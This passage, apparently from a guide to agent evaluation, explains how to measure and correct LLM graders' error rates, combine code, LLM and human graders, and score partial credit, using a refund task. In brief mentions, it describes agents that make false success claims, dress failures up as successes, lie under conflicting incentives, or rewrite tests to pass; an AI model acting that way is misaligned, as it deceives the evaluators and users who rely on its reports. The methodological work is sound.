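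Those two error rates apply to the sample, which Koc and colleagues balanced by verdict and type of criterion. In the sample, people confirmed 186 of the grader's 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails. If those shares also hold in the full benchmark, and the grader passes 90% of its criteria, then out of every 1,000 criteria it would make about 55 false passes (900 × 12/198) and 80 correct fails (100 × 64/80). It would therefore pass about 41% of the criteria that people would fail, compared with 16% in the sample, and its false-fail rate would drop from 8% to about 2%.

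A grader can also be less reliable in one category than its overall figure suggests. On safety criteria, people confirmed 81 of the grader's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so an evaluator counting unsafe actions would need to examine those fails before trusting the count. Koc and colleagues did not compare verdicts on whole tasks, although a task passes only if it meets every criterion.

The second step is to decide what the experts can see. *MM-ToolSandBox* gave its experts exactly the information that the LLM grader got, so any disagreement came from judgement, not missing facts. But neither the experts nor the grader can notice an error that this information doesn't show, so it is worth giving the experts full access to the environment for a few runs.

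The last step matters because an evaluator can keep rewording a rubric until the grader gets every known example right. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of whether agents lie, guarded against this with two sets of 30 items. The researchers developed the grading prompt on the first set. They labelled the second set only after finalizing the prompt, and drew it from experimental conditions that the first didn't cover. A grader qualified if it had a kappa of at least 0.70 on both sets and people rejected no more than 15% of the cases it marked as lies. Only two of the models they tried qualified. The chosen grader, GPT-5.1, had a kappa of 0.80 on the first set and 0.83 on the second.

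### Working out the error rates and kappa

Suppose two experts have labelled 200 runs of the refund task and settled their disagreements. They passed 100 runs and failed 100, and the automated grader gave these verdicts:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 95 | 20 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 80 |

The grader accepts 95% of the good runs (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of the bad ones (its specificity). It agrees with people on 175 of the 200 runs, or 87.5%.

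Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for agreement by chance. People passed 50% of the runs and the grader passed 57.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.50 × 0.575 = 28.75% of the runs and both fail 0.50 × 0.425 = 21.25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the grader covers:

```
kappa = (agreement - chance) / (1 - chance)
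      = (0.875 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50)
      = 0.75
```

Both agreement and kappa depend on the share of runs that are good. Suppose people pass 180 of 200 runs and the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader will pass 171 of the good runs and fail 16 of the 20 bad ones, so agreement rises to 93.5%. But chance agreement rises to 80%, so kappa falls to 0.675, even though the grader is no better or worse than before. Evaluators should therefore publish the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate agreement, kappa and the error rates themselves.

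### Correcting the reported pass rate

Suppose the same grader now reports that an agent passed 60% of its new runs. Some of these are false passes, and some of the rejected runs are false fails. The reported rate is related to the true rate by:

```
reported = true * sensitivity + (1 - true) * (1 - specificity)
```

The first term is the good runs that the grader accepts, and the second is the bad runs that it accepts. Rearranging gives the correction:

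```
corrected = (reported + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)
          = (0.60 + 0.80 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 - 1)
          = 0.40 / 0.75
          = 53.3%
```

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM graders.

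This grader overstates true pass rates below 80% and understates those above it. It would report 35% for an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time, and 87.5% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. It also multiplies true differences between agents by the denominator, 0.75, so an improvement of 10 points would appear as 7.5.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, experts passed 44 of 100 runs, while the LLM grader passed 34, with 2 false passes and 12 false fails. This gives the grader a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 96%. The paper recommends reading its success rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for most of its agents. But with these error rates, the grader would overstate the score of any agent whose true success rate was below about 12%. Correcting the highest published rate, 48.8%, for these errors gives about 65%.

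### Uncertainty from a small set of labels

That 65% is very uncertain because the sensitivity comes from only 44 good runs. Error rates measured on a small sample are themselves estimates, and the correction magnifies their errors. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate as follows, where `t` is the corrected rate, `r` is the reported rate, `n` is the number of new runs, and `good` and `bad` are the numbers of labelled runs of each kind:

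```
variance = (  r * (1 - r) / n
            + (1 - t)^2 * specificity * (1 - specificity) / bad
            + t^2 * sensitivity * (1 - sensitivity) / good )
           / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)^2

95% interval = t ± 1.96 * sqrt(variance)
```

With 1,000 new runs and the 200 labels above, the interval around 53.3% is about 46–60%. With 20 good and 20 bad labelled runs instead, the interval widens to 40–67%. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, it is about 50–81%. Lee and colleagues adjust the formula slightly to make it more reliable for small samples.

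Measures of agreement are uncertain for the same reason. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), people agreed with the LLM graders' label for 33 of 40 messages (82.5%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 92.5%).

An evaluator can get a narrower interval from the same number of labels by choosing which runs to label. In the refund example, most of the uncertainty comes from the grader's behaviour on bad runs. Lee and colleagues' approximate rule would assign about 114 of 200 labels to bad runs and 86 to good ones. No one knows which runs are good before labelling them, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten of each.

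It may be simpler not to use the grader. If experts labelled 200 randomly chosen new runs directly, the interval would also be about 7 points either way. The grader would give a narrower interval only if the evaluator ran it on far more than 1,000 new runs, and even an unlimited number would shrink it only to 5.7 points. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven LLM graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. Using the labels directly would have been more precise for all seven. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected grader was more precise.

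### When error rates don't carry over

The correction becomes much more attractive if an evaluator can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for every new agent. This works only if the grader is equally likely to accept a bad run whichever agent produced it, and the same holds for good runs. The agents can have different success rates, since the formula allows for that.

A grader's error rates may well differ from one agent to another. Suppose the experts labelled runs by an agent that says plainly when a refund has failed, and a new agent is better at making failures sound like successes. The grader might accept 40% of the new agent's bad runs instead of 20%. If it still accepts 95% of good runs and reports a pass rate of 60%, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 36%. An evaluator who reused the old error rates would report 53%.

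The correction can even make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one LLM grader's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

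This happened because the grader was much better at judging one model than the other. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a small error in the estimated rates has a large effect on the result.

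Separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with human labels for the model in question:

```
estimate = people's pass rate on the labelled runs
         + weight * (grader's pass rate on all runs
                     - grader's pass rate on the labelled runs)
```

Suppose people pass 53% of 200 randomly chosen runs by a new refund agent. The automated grader passes 58% of the same runs and 60% of all the agent's runs, so the runs people labelled were probably slightly harder than average. Adding the difference between the grader's two pass rates, with a weight of 1, gives an estimated human pass rate across all runs of 53 + (60 − 58) = 55%. Software usually calculates the weight that makes the estimate most precise, and this weight is very small for a poor grader.

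This method, a version of prediction-powered inference, correctly put Gemma ahead on the biology questions, but its estimate of a 14.9-point lead was much too large. The labelled runs must also be representative. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the true success rate differs between labelled and unlabelled runs, while the 1978 formula does not.

Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model, along with the difference in J between models and its interval. If that interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share error rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put one of them clearly ahead. Agents' transcripts are longer and more varied than exam answers, so there is little reason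 to expect error rates to carry over more reliably. Labelling even a few dozen runs from each new agent would reveal a large change in the grader's error rates.

### How criteria change as people read

People often discover what they care about only after seeing an agent get it wrong, which researchers call criteria drift. Suppose an expert is checking whether an agent's emails give the correct reason for each refund. The first twenty are easy to grade. The next one gives the correct reason but also includes the customer's internal fraud score. No criterion rules this out, but the expert fails the run and from then on also checks for anything the customer shouldn't see.

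The labels now follow two standards. The expert may have passed an earlier email that also revealed a fraud score, in which case the grader can't match both verdicts. The evaluator should write the new requirement as its own criterion, add it to the agent's instructions, and have the expert review the earlier labels.

Heiner and colleagues look for gaps of this kind before they use a task. They collect many attempts by several agents, then check whether the rubric covers what the agents did and whether its scores rank the attempts as an engineer would. After launch, they still reworded about half of the requests, mostly for tone, tidied the rubrics, and changed the number of attempts per task. Scores on the current leaderboard therefore differ from those in the launch announcement, and the paper uses only the current scores.

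Evaluators can change the grading criteria during development, as long as the changes stop before the final test. Hiding which agent produced each run also helps, because an evaluator could otherwise add a requirement that happens to favour a preferred agent.

### When occasional checks are enough

Developers do not need to repeat a full calibration every time they run an evaluation. Anthropic says that occasional human review is enough once a grading system is robust. It recommends reading a sample of transcripts each week and reserving structured studies with trained graders for calibrating LLM graders or judging subjective work. Descript, whose agent edits videos, moved from manual grading to LLM graders that it periodically calibrates against human grading.

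Occasional checks are enough for a grader that has passed a test on unseen labels and is still grading similar agents on similar tasks. The evaluator should calibrate again after changing the grader's model or prompt, adding a new type of task, or testing an agent that works very differently. Scores also deserve a closer look when they jump suddenly or when a decision depends on a difference of a few points.

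Reviewing a small sample of a grader's passes can reveal a high error rate but can't rule out a modest one. If a reviewer reads 30 randomly chosen passes and finds no mistakes, as many as 10% of the grader's passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. After 100 passes without a mistake, that upper limit is about 3%.

Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on runs where two automated graders disagree. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, the two LLM graders disagreed on 5 of the 40 messages that people checked. People rejected the final label on seven of the 40, including three of those five. The graders had agreed on the other four, so reviewers should also read a random sample of messages where the graders agree.

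## Comparing and combining the three kinds of grader

Code, language models and people make different mistakes, so replacing one with another doesn't remove error. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts on 496 tool-using tasks (18.5%), and both code and LLM graders had made mistakes.

| | Code | LLM grader | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Work to write each check, then very little per run | $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts on short texts | Up to an hour or more of an expert's time per verdict |
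| Speed | Usually seconds, longer for large test suites | Seconds for one criterion, up to half an hour for a long run | Minutes to hours |
| Repeatability | Same verdict every time | Some verdicts change on a rerun | Experts often disagree |
| Typical error | Rejects good work in an unexpected form | Accepts plausible failures, though some newer graders are too strict | Misses details, especially when tired |
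| Suitable tasks | Amounts, records, order of steps, working programs | Explanations, tone, free-form reports | Disputed runs, new kinds of task, labels for calibration |

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, three LLM graders took between 2 and 20 minutes to judge 406 criteria about medical conversations, with eight requests running at a time. Grading long agent runs takes more work. In *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025), two LLM graders scored seven stages of a research project on six dimensions each, which took 84 calls and about 713,000 tokens per run. One grader needed 6 to 9 minutes per run and the other 22 to 29.

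These figures leave out the work of building the grader. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) describes MiniWeb, a benchmark of 65 simulated websites. Six annotators took three months to write its 369 tasks and the checks for them. An LLM grader also takes work to build, but evaluators can reuse it on new tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that an expert spent three weeks and 32 experiments on the Universal Verifier, which writes its own criteria for each task.

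### The same runs under three graders

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared all three kinds of grader directly. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents, on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, as successes or failures. A second expert relabelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them. The paper then compared the expert labels with the verdicts of the benchmarks' own code and of 12 LLM graders. The table shows the success rates on WebArena, with GPT-4o as the LLM grader.

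| Agent | Experts | Code | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The code grader understated every agent's success, but by very different amounts. The gap was 16.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and only 3.8 for Qwen2.5-VL, which reversed their order and put Qwen2.5-VL ahead. The LLM grader overstated every agent's success and reversed the same two agents. Both reversals depend on very few runs, since the percentages imply about 78 tasks per agent, and Qwen2.5-VL led by three tasks according to the code grader and two according to the LLM grader. The evidence that the errors varied between agents is stronger.

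Across all five benchmarks, experts agreed with 83.8% of the code's passes, but the code passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. Experts agreed with fewer of the GPT-4o grader's passes (69.8%), but it passed more of the runs they considered successful (83.1%). The GPT-4o grader usually overstated success on the other benchmarks too, with exceptions such as GPT-4o's own runs on complex office tasks, where the grader reported a success rate of 11.5% and the experts reported 18.4%.

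The graders made familiar types of mistakes. The code failed an agent that named the correct national park in a full sentence, because it required the name alone. The LLM grader passed an agent that was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart.

The experts' labels can also be disputed. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 of the runs labelled as successes and judged 8 to be failures under their own guidelines. The code may therefore have been right to fail some of the runs it appeared to fail wrongly.

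### WebJudge and newer comparisons

An LLM grader can do better with more useful evidence. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed WebJudge, which first lists the key requirements of the task. It then scores each screenshot for relevance, keeps the most relevant ones, and judges the run from those screenshots and the agent's actions. It ignores the agent's final message because agents often make false claims there.

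Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on runs from AgentRewardBench. They measured the average gap between each grader's success rates and the experts':

| Grader | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | 5.9 |
| Earlier GPT-4o grader | 8.1 |
| Benchmarks' own code | 9.8 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 10.5 |

False passes and false fails can cancel out, so a grader with a small gap can still give inaccurate verdicts. The o4-mini version had a larger gap than the GPT-4o version because it rejected too many good runs, but experts agreed with 82.0% of its passes and only 73.7% of the GPT-4o version's.

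All these agents and graders use models from 2024 and early 2025. When Rosset and colleagues replaced o4-mini in WebJudge with the newer GPT-5.2, its false-pass rate on 140 runs fell from 22% to 7%, but its false-fail rate rose from 33% to 57%. A newer model can therefore turn a lenient grader into a strict one. Their Universal Verifier, also using GPT-5.2, had a false-pass rate of 1% and a false-fail rate of 32%. They had used those 140 runs to develop it, so its results on another 106 runs, 8% and 31%, are better evidence.

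The most recent comparison comes from MiniWeb, published in October 2026. Its code grader checks a log of every request the agent sends to the websites. Its LLM grader, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reads the same log along with screenshots and written criteria. The two graders agreed on 93.1% of 3,689 runs by ten agents. The LLM grader passed 201 runs that the code grader failed, and the code grader passed 52 that the LLM grader failed.

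Pham-Dinh and colleagues also had a person label 120 runs from an earlier version of the tasks without seeing the graders' verdicts. After weighting the sample to represent all the runs, they estimated that the LLM grader was right 92.2% of the time and the code grader 88.9%. The 95% intervals overlap widely, so neither was clearly better. Both did much better than the graders in AgentRewardBench. Newer models may have helped, but the main reason may be that MiniWeb's developers control the websites and can log every request, which gives both graders better evidence.

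### When every grader must pass

The simplest way to combine graders is to pass a run only if all of them pass it. As with several required criteria, each extra grader is then another chance to reject good work. If each wrongly fails 5% of good runs, and their mistakes are independent, the share of good runs that fail is:

```
1 - 0.95^2 =  9.75%    with two graders
1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6%     with five graders
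```

Five graders that each reject 5% of good runs together reject 5% of them if they all reject the same runs, and 25% if no two reject the same run.

In return, the combination should pass fewer bad runs. If two graders each wrongly pass 20% of bad runs independently, both pass only 4% of them. But this works only when both can detect the fault. A grader that checks the agent's email for a correct explanation won't catch a missing refund that the database check overlooks. Adding a grader for a separate requirement broadens the evaluation, but it doesn't provide a second check on the requirements already covered.

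MiniWeb's audit makes it possible to estimate what different combinations would do with real runs. These figures come from weighting each group of audited runs by its size:

| A run passes if | Good runs failed | Bad runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| the code passes it | 24% | about 1% |
| the LLM grader passes it | 17% | about 0.5% |
| both pass it | 27% | none found |
| either passes it | 13% | about 1.5% |

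Accepting a pass from either grader would work best here, since both rarely passed bad runs. If their mistakes were independent, both would fail only about 4% of good runs (24% of 17%), but they failed an estimated 13%. Good runs that are hard for one grader to recognise seem to be hard for the other too. The 13% figure is rough because it depends on three good runs that the person found among 30 that both graders had failed.

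Besides requiring every grader to pass or setting a minimum combined score, Anthropic lists a hybrid of the two.

### Reviewing only the rejections

A second grader can also review only the runs that the first one marks as failed, which saves money and often turns up wrong verdicts. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because of the grader and sometimes because the task was broken.

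If an LLM grader reviews the runs that code rejects, a run passes when either grader accepts it. This reduces false fails but can add false passes. Suppose code wrongly fails 10 of 100 good refund runs and wrongly passes 2 of 100 bad ones. The LLM grader then reviews the 108 rejected runs and accepts 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It correctly passes 8 more good runs but wrongly passes about 20 more bad ones. The measured pass rate rises from 46% with code alone to 60% with both graders, while the true rate is 50%.

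If the LLM grader accepted only 2% of the bad runs it reviewed, the reported rate would be 51%. The LLM grader therefore needs a very low false-pass rate, especially when the agent usually fails and most of the rejections are correct.

Research on grading mathematics answers shows both possibilities. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), having a language model review the answers that code rejected raised the acceptance rate for correct answers by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were correct. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such research, reports that LLM graders lean towards accepting answers, and that answers on which graders disagreed were mostly wrong. In MiniWeb's audit, by contrast, the person accepted 34 of the 36 runs that only the LLM grader had passed. An evaluator can find out which pattern applies by labelling a sample of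 disputed runs.

The reviewer also needs enough evidence to overturn a verdict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, two LLM graders found 14 and 10 of the runs that the benchmarks' graders had wrongly failed. Without screenshots, they found only 8 and 6.

### A cascade for numerical answers

Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, arranged graders in a cascade for a data-analysis agent. The agent answered 153 questions with numerical answers, and its output mixed code, tables and commentary. The cascade has three layers:

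1. A strict grader extracts numbers with text patterns and passes the run if the closest one is within 2% of the recorded answer.
2. An LLM grader, GPT-4o-mini, reads the full output of each rejected run, finds the intended answer and allows a 3% difference.
3. A person checks excerpts of up to 100 characters and opens the full transcript where necessary.

To measure the graders' errors, a person reviewed all 153 full transcripts and found 72 correct answers and 81 wrong ones.

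| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, using the last number in the output | 19 of 72 (26%) | 0 of 81 |
| Strict, searching the passage most related to the question | 62 of 72 (86%) | 0 of 81 |
| Strict, then LLM grader | 70 of 72 (97%) | 0 of 81 |

Most of the improvement came from finding the right number, with no language model involved. But even the better search sometimes failed. In one run, the agent correctly calculated a probability of 0.61, but the strict grader extracted the 2 from an instruction in the agent's code to round to two decimals. The LLM grader found the 0.61.

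All 70 accepted answers were correct, but with a sample of that size, the true precision could be as low as 96%. Judging from the short excerpts alone, the person matched the final label on 136 of 153 tasks (89%), and was more reliable at confirming wrong answers than correct ones. Short excerpts are therefore useful for deciding which transcripts to read in full.

The labels came from one person who had seen the automated verdicts, though a numerical answer leaves little room for opinion. The cascade also relied on the agent's replies to follow-up messages, which the software sent on 98 tasks to ask for a single number. Without those messages, the LLM grader would have accepted only 25 of the 72 correct answers. Asking the agent for a clear answer is often easier than building a grader that can find an unclear one.

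### Test results as evidence

In that cascade, a pass from the strict grader is final. In sudo L7, Heiner and colleagues instead give test results to the LLM grader "as evidence, never as a score". On 44 of the 60 tasks, once the agent finishes, software runs checks (usually the project's own tests) and marks any failures that existed before the agent's change. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, reads the results with the transcript and the changed code. It can also run the program before giving a verdict on each criterion.

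Working code can still be the wrong thing to build. In one task, a user of a charity app asked whether people could split their donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new system for this, and its 267 tests passed, but the app already had the feature. Under the rubric, an agent scores higher if it points this out and asks what the user needs. A grader that relied on the tests would have accepted the duplicate system.

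This arrangement also lets the LLM grader accept a valid patch that fails an overly narrow test. If an agent rewrites a test to make it pass, the grader has both the edit and the test result. But the grader can also dismiss a test failure that was correct, so treating test results as evidence makes the most sense when the tests are known to be imperfect. If the refund is missing from the database, the LLM grader should not be able to change the verdict.

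The LLM grader assesses each criterion without access to its severity. Software then applies the severities to determine whether the attempt passes. Evaluators can therefore change the pass rule without paying to grade every attempt again.

### Assigning the refund requirements

The right mix depends heavily on the tasks. Code grades almost every goal in TimeWarp, where most answers are facts. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, an LLM grader handles 30.7% of the subtasks. Koc and colleagues use an LLM grader for 90 of their 100 everyday tasks, because most of those require a note, a reply or an edited file.

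The refund task can be divided as follows:

| Requirement | Grader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The right order has one processed refund of $80, or a listed equivalent | Code | The database holds the exact amount and order number |
| Nothing else in the database changes, apart from the permitted email | Code | Comparing snapshots covers every table |
| An identity check succeeds before payment | Code | The transcript records each call and its result in order |
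| The refund rules are in the transcript before payment | Code | It can search for the text of the rules |
| The agent opens no other customer's records | Code | The transcript shows each lookup, although the database doesn't change |
| The agent gives a reason that matches the shop's rules | LLM grader | A correct reason can take many forms |
| The closing message is true | LLM grader | It can compare free text with the database result |
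| The agent responds considerately to a frustrated customer | LLM grader | Tone is hard to express in code |
| An unlisted kind of refund is acceptable | Person | The answer depends on what the shop wants |

Code graders are particularly important for detecting side effects, which are unwanted changes an agent makes during a task. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer LLM graders on 292 runs from AgentRewardBench. Their F1 scores were 84% to 90% for detecting repetitive loops but only 27% to 34% for detecting side effects, though the second range is imprecise because only 19 runs had side effects. Code can detect unwanted database changes more reliably by comparing snapshots from before and after the run.

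*trajectory-judge* adds evidence for enforcing particular rules instead of a full sequence. Its eight rules about things like amounts, identity and order caught every fault of four types but missed two other types. Adding a required sequence caught all 50 calls to the wrong tool but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the eight rules had passed.

The LLM grader should be given the database result when it judges the closing message. If the refund is missing, the run fails whatever the message says, but the grader can use the result to tell a false promise of the money from a true admission of the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, points out that a database check can't show where the agent went wrong, so the LLM grader can also help find the mistake by reading transcripts of failed runs.

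A person should review runs in which the customer received $80 but the database check failed. If the shop accepts the new kind of refund, the author can add it to the list of correct states, and the code can grade similar runs from then on.

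## Partial credit: formulas, weights and limits

Once graders have judged each requirement of the refund task, the evaluator must combine their verdicts into a score. The simplest rule passes a run only if it meets every requirement, so an agent that crashes on its first step gets the same result as one that finds the order, verifies the customer and then can't get process_refund to work. Anthropic uses a similar example to argue for partial credit, which gives a run that meets only some of the requirements a score between zero and full marks.

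Failed runs often contain a lot of correct work. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of benchmarks on research tasks, runs that scored zero under pass-or-fail grading still passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average. Pass-or-fail grading may be hiding real progress, or agents may be able to pass many of the test cases without getting close to finishing the task. A partial score is useful only to the extent that passing test cases reflects real progress.

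### From a fraction to a weighted sum

The most basic partial score is the fraction of criteria that a run meets. A weighted sum lets some criteria count for more than others:

```
fraction     = criteria met / all criteria
weighted sum = weight_1 * score_1 + weight_2 * score_2 + ...
```

The weights add up to 1, and each criterion's score is between 0 and 1. For the refund task, the author could choose these weights:

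| Criterion | Weight | The run meets it if |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identified | 0.2 | The agent finds the right order and establishes that it qualifies |
| Customer verified | 0.2 | An identity check succeeds |
| Refund made | 0.4 | The database has one processed refund of $80, or a listed equivalent |
| Confirmation | 0.1 | The customer gets a message that correctly states whether the shop has paid |
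| Tone | 0.1 | The agent responds considerately |

The confirmation criterion needs careful wording. If it required only an email, an agent could earn 0.1 by confirming a refund that never happened. As written, it also rewards an agent that admits the payment failed.

The next table applies several scoring rules to five runs. Under the threshold rule, a run passes if its weighted sum is at least 0.7. The last column adds a blocker and a gate.

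| Run | Every criterion met? | Fraction | Weighted sum | Threshold | Blocker and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | Pass | 1.0 | 1.0 | Pass | 1.0 |
| Pays, but is curt and sends no confirmation | Fail | 0.6 | 0.8 | Pass | 0.8 |
| Does everything except pay | Fail | 0.8 | 0.6 | Fail | 0.5 |
| Pays without verifying the customer | Fail | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pass | 0 |
| Stops immediately | Fail | 0 | 0 | Fail | 0 |

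Scoring by the fraction of checks passed ranks a polite agent that never makes the payment above a curt one that does. Weighting the checks corrects that ranking, but it also gives 0.8 to an agent that paid a stranger, which is enough to pass the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold turns a partial score back into a pass or fail, so it needs a justification. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) bases its threshold on expert opinion. The benchmark has 100 investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model, and a typical rubric has more than 100 criteria. Bankers rated the agents' work on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is", and the researchers looked for the score that best predicted one of the top two ratings.

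The researchers set the threshold at 80%. Work scoring above it was 3.35 times as likely to get a good rating as work scoring below it. One banker's rating predicted another's about equally well, with a ratio of 3.68. The researchers chose the threshold using the same ratings they tested it on, so it would probably do a little worse on new ones.

The exercise also shows that an unexplained average can mislead. Only 16% of outputs from the best model, GPT-5.4, reached the threshold, and the bankers rated none of the outputs they saw as ready to send. Yet the model's mean score was about 58%, which might suggest work that is more than half usable.

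### Blockers and gates

The scoring rule for ExpertCrowd-SWE, a benchmark of coding tasks written by practising engineers, handles essential requirements separately by adding two kinds of condition to the weighted sum (Vrdoljak et al., November 2026). A blocker is an essential criterion that caps the score below full marks if it fails. A gate is a precondition that sets the score to zero if it fails.

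```
score = 0                         if any gate fails
        min(weighted sum, cap)    if all gates pass but a blocker fails
        weighted sum              otherwise
```

In the refund task, the refund itself is a blocker, and missing it caps the score at 0.5. A run that misses only the refund has a weighted sum of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it scores 0.5. The cap doesn't raise lower scores, so an agent that identifies the problem and then stops still scores 0.2.

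An agent that pays a customer before an identity check succeeds fails the gate and scores 0, however well it does everything else. Verification is also a criterion worth 0.2. An agent that neither verifies the customer nor pays loses the 0.2 but passes the gate, because it hasn't put anyone's money at risk.

A gate has no weight, so an agent earns nothing by passing it. Gates therefore suit conditions that an idle agent would satisfy, such as leaving other customers' records alone. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, one gate requires the agent to leave the project's existing tests unedited.

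Gates can be too severe. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gives a score of zero to any run that fails a mandatory requirement in a simulated bank. On tasks that required approval for a payment, 41 runs scored zero for this reason. In one, the agent transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650. In five others, the agent paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. Underpaying is an error, but a bank would probably consider it less serious than an unauthorised payment of thousands of dollars. A blocker might suit underpayments better than a gate.

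A grader's mistake also lowers the score more when it involves a gate. Wrongly marking the agent's tone as poor takes 0.1 off the run's score, while wrongly reporting a failed identity check reduces the score to zero. Evaluators should use code to check gates wherever they can, and read the transcripts of runs that score zero. They should also keep the verdicts on individual criteria so developers can see what else the agent did.

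### Other ways to treat essential criteria

Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, compare two other rules for a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks. Both divide the criteria into critical and non-critical ones. Mind2Web 2, an earlier benchmark of web research, gives a run zero if it fails any critical criterion. If the run meets them all, its score is the average of the non-critical criteria. Gandhi and colleagues found that this often gave nothing to agents that had made real progress, so they replaced it with a softer formula:

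```
score = critical average - 0.3 * (1 - non-critical average)
```

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose the critical criteria in the refund task are identifying the problem, verifying the customer and paying the refund. The table shows how each rule treats two of the earlier runs.

| Run | Mind2Web 2 | PPT-Eval | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays, but is curt and sends no confirmation | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
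| Does everything except pay | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The PPT-Eval rule makes sense for slides because a person can finish a half-edited presentation. It works badly for refunds because it gives almost the same score whether or not the customer got the money.

To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had the benchmark's own annotators make two to four versions of the output file for each of 30 tasks, ranging from no progress to perfect completion. The rubric scores had a Kendall's tau, a rank correlation like Spearman's, of 0.77 with the intended levels of progress. The result is encouraging, but an agent may fail in ways the annotators didn't imagine.

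### What partial credit showed about seven coding agents

ExpertCrowd-SWE's developers chose tasks that current models find difficult, which is where pass-or-fail grading reveals least. Each of seven models attempted each task five times. (Gemini 3.8 Flash had no valid run on one of the 100 tasks.)

| Model | Mean score | Runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
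| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

Pass-or-fail grading would put the last four models between 1.0% and 3.8%, or 5 to 19 successes in about 500 runs each. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%.

Partial credit is useful here because one difference is now large compared with its uncertainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Qwen 3.8 Max by 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0. Partial credit did not separate the other three, whose differences could all be due to the choice of tasks. The wider range of scores is not an improvement by itself, since multiplying every score by three would also widen it.

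The models rank in nearly the same order in both columns. The main exception is Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a slightly higher mean score than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but a third as many complete solutions. Neither gap is firm evidence that one model is better.

The blockers and gates affected about one run in ten. Blockers reduced the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and gates set 80 to zero. Stronger agents lost more because they had more marks to lose. Without these rules, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 percentage points higher and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.1 points higher, but the ranking would have stayed the same.

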